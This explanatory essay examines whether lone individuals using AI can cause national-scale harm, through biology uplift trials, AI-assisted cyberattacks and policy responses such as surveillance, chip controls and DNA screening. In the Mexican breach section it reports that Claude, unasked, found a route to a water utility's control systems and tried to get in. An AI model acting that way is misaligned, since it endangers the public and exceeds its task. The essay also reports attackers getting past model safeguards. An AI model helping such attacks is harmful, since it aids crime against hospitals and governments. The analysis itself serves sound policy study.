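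Results changed as the models improved. In May 2025 Anthropic described a planning exercise in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and people who also had the model averaged 63 per cent. The groups were small, though, and a plan that scores well may still fail.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On most of the question sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had worked without it.

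### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resembled making a virus. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

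The main test consisted of three of the tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, compared with four of the 77 who had AI. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

AI did help with parts of the work. About 69 per cent of the people with AI kept human cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. The people with AI also reached that standard about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6.

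So few people completed the three tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of doing so, the main comparison would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The result rules out a very large effect, such as AI turning most novices into competent virologists, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work for only four hours a day, were not allowed to study at home and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take years.

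### Why the written and practical results differ

An AI model can often supply the right answers on a written test, but in a laboratory the person has to carry out the procedure by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both halves of the Boston trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching a skilled person work teaches things that text does not.

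Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad, and may waste a week on a model's wrong suggestion that an expert might have spotted. Hong and colleagues found that the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

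The trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge protects the world from amateurs. Students usually learn to grow cells from a supervisor, yet more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves. Participants did worse at a task that required them to choose the right genetic material and supplies, where the models often gave wrong answers. Those answers depend on ordinary, written knowledge, and later models are likely to correct them. Better models could therefore raise the success rate even if they did not improve anyone's manual skills.

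### Newer models

The models in the Boston trial are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced a long way since then. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for its current models. This uncertainty does not show that the current models can give such help, and the company describes its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

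The same report describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that worried Anthropic. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-backed research programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In one case, two of the company's weaker models gave a researcher mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis over several weeks. In another, the more capable Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. This suggests that newer models can do much more of the intellectual work, but the people in these cases already had laboratories and colleagues.

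A small group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets used the AI model Claude in place of human software engineers, giving different jobs to several copies of the model. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built some simulation tools that it could use without Claude. AI had filled several jobs in the project, but the group still had to supply a rocket that worked.

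### Computer attacks before AI agents

Laboratories matter much less in computing, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. Individuals could already cause widespread disruption decades ago. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but the program spread much faster than he intended and slowed or stopped an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then on the internet. Within days, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

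Morris had no helpers and no special resources, so his worm is one of the clearest cases of someone reaching a large share of a system through technical skill alone. But the internet of 1988 was small and barely defended, and few people depended on it. A worm that reached a tenth of today's internet would do far more harm, but far more people now work to prevent that.

The 2022 attack on Costa Rica was much more damaging and came from a much larger group, a Russian-speaking criminal gang called Conti. Conti locked or stole its victims' data and demanded money. Its leaked internal messages showed it had roughly 60 to 100 people on salaries, with managers and recruiters. From April it attacked the finance ministry and other public bodies, 27 in all according to President Rodrigo Chaves. Tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks. Chaves declared a national emergency, the first any country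 is known to have declared because of a cyberattack.

Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and threatened to overthrow the government if it did not pay. It also urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets and demand that the government pay. The government refused, few people protested on Conti's behalf, and the country gradually restored its systems with foreign help. Conti could do considerable damage in Costa Rica but had almost no power to rule it. The person who claimed the attack called it a "demo version" and promised more serious attacks with a larger team, which suggests that experienced criminals thought team size still mattered.

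Conti's large membership was also a weakness. After its leaders declared their support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, someone with access to its internal messages published tens of thousands of them. The gang stopped operating under that name a few months later.

### One operator with AI agents

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software, can now do much of the work that Conti paid people to do. Companies that sell AI or computer security have published several cases since 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from organisations such as hospitals and emergency services and then demand money. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or very small group that broke into network security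 devices around the world. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude describes an activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks.

| Attacker | When | Result | What stopped or limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal | Summer 2025 | Potentially at least 17 organisations affected in a month, with ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 | Anthropic banned the accounts |
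| One person or a very small group | January–February 2026 | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Well-defended targets kept the attacker out |
| One French-speaking activist | Spring 2026 | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic found and disrupted the campaign |

The activist probably did the most lasting harm to individuals. Working alone, this person stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, combined them with data from earlier leaks and published a service where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Not long ago, building such a service would have taken a team of programmers. The activist ran the campaign using AI access stolen from other customers.

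Amazon's case shows the limits more clearly. According to AWS, the attacker had low to moderate technical skill and depended on AI at every stage. AI let this person produce as much as a team could, but it did not give them an expert's judgement. The models produced accurate plans, but the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan. When a target had good defences, the attacker moved to an easier one. The attacker had also left plans and stolen data unprotected online, which is how Amazon learned so much.

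All these accounts come from companies with something to gain. A security firm sells protection against the attacks it describes, and an AI company may want to look vigilant or may not mind people thinking its products are powerful. Outsiders can rarely check the details. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed an earlier November 2025 Anthropic report about suspected Chinese state hackers because it included no technical evidence that others could examine.

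### The Mexican breach

The breach of Mexican government agencies is better documented because Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found online a large record that the attacker had left behind, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that, by Gambit's account, the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data from bodies including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments. According to Check Point's digest, the campaign affected nine government agencies and ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

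Sources outside Gambit support several parts of its story. Anthropic investigated, confirmed that someone had got past Claude's safeguards, and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts that the attacker had used, but it said its models had refused to help, which conflicts with what Gambit reported. The security company Dragos examined more than 350 of the recovered files, and its *AI in the Breach* concludes that Claude did most of the technical work and that OpenAI's models analysed much of the stolen data.

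Other parts are less certain. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. The most often repeated figure, 195 million taxpayer records, is larger than Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it cannot be one record per living taxpayer. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Check Point describes a single operator, but nobody has identified the attacker, so the number of people involved is inferred from the files.

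The most important finding about national harm concerns a water utility serving the Monterrey area. After the attacker had badly compromised the utility's office network, Claude recognised a possible route to the systems that control the water supply, although it had not been asked to look for industrial equipment. Dragos found no sign that the attacker knew anything about such systems. Claude then tried to get in and failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker ever reached the controls.

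In this case AI supplied knowledge the attacker lacked and had not thought to ask for, but not a new kind of attack. Dragos says the techniques were familiar and that AI cut days or weeks of work to hours. Basic security still protected the water supply. If the denials are wrong and the higher figures right, one person stole data from much of a national government. That is a serious crime, but it did less visible damage than Conti did in Costa Rica, where public services stopped.

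### Which obstacles AI removes

The cases can be sorted by what held people back. The last column is a judgement about AI as it was in late 2026.

| Case | Main obstacle | Kind of obstacle | Does AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Materials | No |
| Aum's biological work | Practical skill, and honest criticism inside the cult | Tacit knowledge and organisation | Partly |
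| Soviet programme | Passing skills between people under secrecy and poor management | Tacit knowledge and organisation | Partly, and mostly for small teams |
| Anthrax letters | For anyone outside a laboratory, access to one | Materials and training | Training in part, materials no |
| Novices in Boston | Wrong information and lack of practice | Knowledge of both kinds | Slightly in 2025, probably more now |
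| Attacks on computers | Skilled labour | Knowledge and organisation | Largely, if the target is poorly defended |

AI is best at supplying written knowledge. Lack of that knowledge was never the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb, and it was only one of several obstacles to making a biological weapon. It was most of what prevented people from carrying out cyberattacks, because a cyberweapon is information and an attacker can use it without handling physical materials.

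In computing, AI also does the work of an organisation. Conti needed recruiters and managers because it needed dozens of people, but a lone operator with AI agents doesn't have to recruit, pay or trust anyone. In the earlier formula, such a person has a little M, the work of machines under someone's command, without owning an AI company. But the three attackers Anthropic caught, in Yemen, in Europe and in the extortion case, all depended on a model that Anthropic could shut off.

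Biology lies between nuclear weapons and computing. Dangerous organisms occur in nature and in many laboratories, so materials are a weaker barrier than they are for a nuclear bomb. The work also takes hands-on skill, and AI has so far lowered that barrier only a little. If Amodei is right that people with the ability rarely have the motive, even a small reduction matters, because it would give the ability to some people who already have the motive. The barrier could fall much further if robots or commercial laboratories did the physical work on a customer's instructions, though staff at a commercial laboratory might ask what the order was for.

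The evidence therefore supports different answers for different technologies. One person with AI can now rob or disrupt many poorly defended organisations in several countries at once. One expert with a laboratory can kill several people and frighten a nation. No known case shows one person, with or without AI, causing deaths on a national scale. The most useful new evidence would come from repeating the Boston trial, still with a harmless virus, but with current models, longer deadlines and participants who had to plan the whole project themselves. If a third of the novices with AI finished and hardly any of those without it did, it would no longer be reasonable to treat tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier.

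## What governments could do if individuals had the power to destroy

A government that waits until one person has caused deaths on a national scale may have very little time to respond. States have mostly learned to defend themselves against other states, and some of their usual methods work badly against one person with a dangerous tool.

### Deterring people with little to lose

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from nuclear attack partly because each expected the other to retaliate. A threat like this works only if the attacker thinks the victim can find them and hurt them enough. As a rough rule, it deters an attack if

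q × L > G

where q is the chance of punishment, L is what the attacker would lose and G is what they hope to gain, all as the attacker sees them.

For a government, q and L are both large. Radar shows where a missile came from, and a country has cities, armed forces and leaders who want to stay alive. An individual who values an attack at 10 and their own life and freedom at 100 would be deterred by a 20 per cent chance of capture, because the expected loss of 20 is more than the 10 they would gain. Someone who puts the same value on the attack but values their life at only 5 would go ahead even if capture were certain. This is why Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against the most destructive technologies, even if the police catch every attacker.

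Finding an attacker can take years. The hunt for Kaczynski lasted seventeen years, and people still argue about who sent the anthrax letters. An engineered disease might look like a natural outbreak at first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI may also make cyberattacks harder to trace, which could encourage attackers and make a conflict between great powers more likely.

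Better detective work would help deter attackers who value their freedom. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to trace a biological attack as a form of deterrence, alongside early detection and fast recovery. Resilience can discourage even attackers who are willing to die, because they still want the attack to succeed. It is less likely to discourage someone who would be satisfied with a few hundred deaths.

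Governments can also threaten whoever shelters an attacker. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for protecting al-Qaeda. But a host government can only hand over people it knows about, and someone working alone in a rented flat doesn't need its protection.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think deterrence could still work between states competing over AI. They expect that if one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by attacking its data centres in an extreme case. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This kind of deterrence depends on the project needing a huge, expensive data centre that satellites can see. A lone attacker doesn't need one, so for terrorists and other unpredictable actors they recommend limiting what these people can do instead of trying to influence what they want.

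### Whether defence can keep up

If threats do not prevent attacks, a government has to make the attacks fail. One way to measure the offence-defence balance is to compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender has spent. If overcoming $1 million of defences costs $3 million, the ratio is 3:1 and the technology favours defence. A government can outspend an individual many thousands of times over, so one person can threaten a country only if the technology enormously favours attack or if much of the country's spending protects the wrong things. An individual who spends $100,000 to defeat $1 billion of defences, for example, succeeds at a ratio of 1:10,000.

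*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses several simple models to show that the ratio can also change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little to stop an army, which can go round it. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the attacker's larger army may achieve less than the smaller one would have against half a wall. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost.

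Their model of computer security works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then, on average:

A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides are equally good at finding them.

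| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later they help the defender, who by then has found so many flaws that few are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They add that attackers and defenders who use similar automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

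A lone attacker is usually weaker than the defender, but the defender still has to be thorough. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 5 while the defender finds and fixes 50, the attacker can still use 2.5 on average. The defender has to fix more than 80 to bring that average below one.

More spending by both sides does not always favour defence in the end. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor misses a fifth of the time. On average, two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism to later work, so their models do not show whether more spending would eventually favour defence against biological attacks.

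### Computing and biology compared

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that computer defence works where people put it in place. The attacker who used AI to break into more than 600 network devices gave up on well-defended targets, and ordinary security kept the Mexican attacker and Claude away from Monterrey's water controls. But both attackers found plenty of easier targets. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, whereas in reality someone has to install the repair. A web browser that updates itself is much safer than a power or water system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that these systems may run for years with known flaws, because their operators cannot easily switch them off or because the company that wrote the software has closed.

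AI that finds flaws could therefore make new software safer while making old equipment more dangerous. How quickly organisations install fixes may matter as much as how good the defenders' AI is. A government could help without new technology by paying small hospitals and water companies to replace their oldest systems.

A biological attack is harder to carry out successfully than a cyberattack, but also harder to stop. The novices in the Boston trial gained little from the AI of mid-2025, while attackers with little skill were soon using AI to break into computers around the world. But a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured while the disease spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that biology favours attackers, and note that many viruses still have no cure.

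Detecting an attack early helps the defender a great deal. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and cases double every five days. There would be 6,400 cases after 30 days and about 410,000 after 60, so detecting the outbreak on day 30 instead of day 60 would leave doctors with one sixty-fourth as many patients.

General protection, such as clean indoor air, masks and spare hospital capacity, also works against diseases that nobody has seen before. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand such protection deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI may design vaccines faster, but it cannot by itself build the factories or persuade people to be vaccinated, and persuading them takes trust as well as knowledge.

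### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which a few people could cause devastation. Governments could restrict technology, change people's motives, use policing to stop people before they cause harm, or set up global governance.

He thinks stopping technological progress altogether is unrealistic, but that changing the order in which inventions arrive could help. Researchers could work faster on protective technologies, such as systems for detecting outbreaks, and more slowly on dangerous ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not justify making bombs easier to build. He would also prefer that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Restrictions like these can delay a threat,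 but they cannot protect a country from a weapon made of things everyone already owns.

Governments could try to change people's motives, but Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do it. It might take one person with a terrible germ or thousands with smaller weapons. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere from one to a million, on a scale where each step is ten times the last, the range has six steps. Halving the number of would-be attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a step, or 5 per cent of the range.

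This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which halving each person's chance of attacking halves the average number of attacks. If each attack would destroy one city, halving the number of attacks would save many cities. It would do much less to prevent the end of civilisation if a single attack could be enough to cause it.

People's motives matter more while only a small group has the power to destroy. If a new technique works only in certain laboratories, carefully vetting job applicants there could make the first few years considerably safer.

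### Surveillance of everyone

Because the first two responses leave gaps, Bostrom considers what it would take to prevent almost every attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which guards can watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's names and faces until investigators need them.

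Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. At that price, covering today's population of about 8.3 billion would cost nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system might still save money, because it would also prevent ordinary crime.

The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and false alarms could easily raise it. If each person set off one alarm a week and an official could review 20 an hour, the system would need about 12 million full-time officials. At $50,000 each, they would use up half of the budget, not counting the cameras.

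False alarms would also harm innocent people. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, and the system identifies every plotter but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. The police would arrest 100,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that once attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. To meet even that standard, the system could flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

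Surveillance would also have to be ready before the danger was obvious. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off.

His last response is global governance, because one country's surveillance cannot stop an attacker in another. If a single germ could kill billions, he argues, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it could impose safety measures on everyone else.

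Bostrom says that the arguments on both sides are weighty and leaves open whether governments should do all this. The Next Web (2019), a technology news site, called the four responses terrifying but noted that he was not endorsing the hypothesis. A Substack essay, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, questions whether the danger justifies such measures, since few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is a good reason to try narrower measures first, though even a few people could be enough to cause one if the weapon were powerful.

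### Keeping dangerous AI away from attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose focusing controls on the tools instead of watching everyone. They would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said, and a chip taken to an unauthorised country could switch itself off.

Companies would also guard their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They do not think companies can keep out a superpower's best spies without crippling their own research, partly because many leading researchers are foreign. They also want an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model that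 matches an expert virologist's abilities, because published weights cannot be taken back.

The comparison with uranium is only partly convincing. Every atomic bomb needs its own supply of enriched uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has an AI model can copy it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Chip controls could therefore stop a small group from training a leading model but would do little about a dangerous one that was already public. The agreement not to publish would have to hold in every country, because a model released in one would be available to attackers everywhere.

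For models that companies keep on their own computers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check both questions and answers, and verify customers' identities so that virologists can get help that anonymous users cannot. Governments would test the safeguards, because much of what is known about weapons is secret. A developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause a disaster.

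By 2025 some AI systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards before one succeeded. That would stop most impatient attackers, but the protection is incomplete. The person who broke into Mexican government systems got past Claude's safeguards, and the rocket builders in Yemen did so for some requests. Customer checks matter because they help a company ban someone who keeps trying.

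Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law lists the questions a model must refuse, so developers still make many of the detailed decisions about safeguards.

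### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders could stop an attacker who has good instructions but needs materials. Laboratories often buy made-to-order DNA from companies, which can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. For years American companies did this voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that life-science researchers who receive federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred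 from federal grants for up to five years. The policy will take effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027.

The rules do not cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money, including the lone attackers who worry people most. Many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but those that serve only private buyers can save money by not screening. A future president could also change the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

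*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises what three scientists told the journal *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said it was uncertain whether the responsible agency would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules would make misuse harder, though he found some of the wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and that attackers could get dangerous organisms in other ways. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

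Some funders have set screening goals for the whole industry. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still miss a dangerous order, so the funders also want to keep attackers from knowing which ones. This uncertainty helps because a failed order can lead the police to the attacker.

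Screening buyers restricts freedom far less than making everyone wear a camera, because it affects only people who buy certain products. It works as long as an attacker needs something from a supplier, as bombers once needed dynamite.

### The danger of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to Bostrom's surveillance proposal is that it might replace the danger from lone attackers with a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that a system of cameras in people's homes would be "difficult to dismantle, and prove too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people took charge. Governments might use the system lawfully for many years before that happened.

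Such a dictatorship could last a long time. Hume's emperor was in danger once his guards learned how many of them hated him, but a ruler with freedom tags could hear the first guard who complained. Surveillance and the automated armies that make people fear AI-enabled coups could together protect a ruler from almost everyone whose refusal to obey has brought down governments in the past.

A world government would add to the danger. People under a bad government today can sometimes flee abroad, and they can see that other countries do things differently. Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

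He offers several replies. Designers could require several independent groups to agree before the system can be used, and could show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Encryption could enforce some of these limits. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic after an attack, and that some risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the alternative was the destruction of civilisation.

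The second reply is persuasive about timing, because frightened governments do pass sweeping laws and it is better to argue about safeguards before an emergency. Dividing control is harder to rely on, because the groups have to remain independent for as long as the system exists. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone captures the whole system, the chance over a century is about 39 per cent. Small yearly risks of a devastating attack add up in the same way. The case for surveillance therefore depends on which risk is larger, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

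Surveillance might also make more people want to attack, since some would see a government that watches them constantly as an enemy worth destroying. This would matter a great deal unless the system caught everyone.

Both dangers are hard to reverse, which favours measures that a later government can undo. A country can repeal a law on DNA orders or change the rules on chip exports. It can also stockpile masks without giving anyone power over critics. These measures would not stop every attack that Bostrom imagines, but they address the methods available now. The argument for universal surveillance becomes strong only if a weapon appears that is extremely destructive and cannot be controlled by restricting its materials.

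### Cooperation, competition or monopoly

Governments' options also depend on their relations with one another. Governments could cooperate against lone attackers, compete in ways that spread dangerous tools, or let a few states or companies monopolise those tools.

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous materials before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard AI chips for the same reason. They are much less optimistic about a general pause in AI development, since armed forces want some of the most dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Bostrom notes that decades of fear during the Cold War led to only limited nuclear disarmament. Cooperation is therefore most likely on a narrow set of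 controls that require the great powers to give up little.

Small countries would be safer in this outcome, but they would mostly follow rules that larger countries wrote. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that rules on access to the American market could spread DNA screening around the world without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Small countries would still have some bargaining power. If one unguarded laboratory anywhere could endanger everyone, rich countries would have good reason to pay for its security, and a reason to intervene if the local government refused.

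Experts would become more influential, because it takes technical knowledge to judge which DNA sequences are dangerous and whether an AI model is safe to release. But politicians would still negotiate the agreements and decide whether to enforce them. After 1945, most scientists from the American bomb project wanted international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence over the decision.

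If states compete without restrictions, the same tools would make small countries both more capable and more vulnerable. A small country could use cheap AI to hack or deter a larger neighbour, but a criminal gang could also use it against that country. Rich states can afford vaccine factories and large security agencies, while Costa Rica needed foreign help to recover from the Conti ransomware attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that they are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they then need expensive armed forces to prevent war, and the wars that do happen are large. The model does not include lone attackers, who would add to the cost of defence without being part of any peace settlement.

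Competition would raise demand for people who can defend networks and stop epidemics, at least until AI could do their jobs. It could weaken politicians, because people obey governments partly in return for protection. Hobbes thought subjects had a duty to obey a ruler only as long as he could protect them. But frightened people may rally behind a leader who promises safety, so a politician who wins their trust after an attack might become more powerful, whether or not the promised measures work.

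If one state had a monopoly on dangerous tools, that might do the most to keep them from individuals, provided that nobody stole or leaked them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government project to establish such a monopoly would be very dangerous, because rivals would notice the project and might attack it. The greatest danger might therefore come while the state was still trying to establish its monopoly.

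Small countries would then depend on the owner's goodwill, as Ukraine depended on Starlink. A few could bargain because they make something the owner needs, as Taiwan makes advanced chips, though this would also make them targets. Others might get medicines and protection from the owner but would have no other supplier if the owner cut them off.

Experts inside the monopoly would have power only while its owner needed them. Once AI could do their research, they would be as dispensable as the atomic scientists were in July 1945. Politicians might control the monopoly if the state owned it, or have to bargain with its owner if that was a company. In either case, voters and officials would need a way to refuse the owner's orders, and they would have to secure it before machines could do the work without them.
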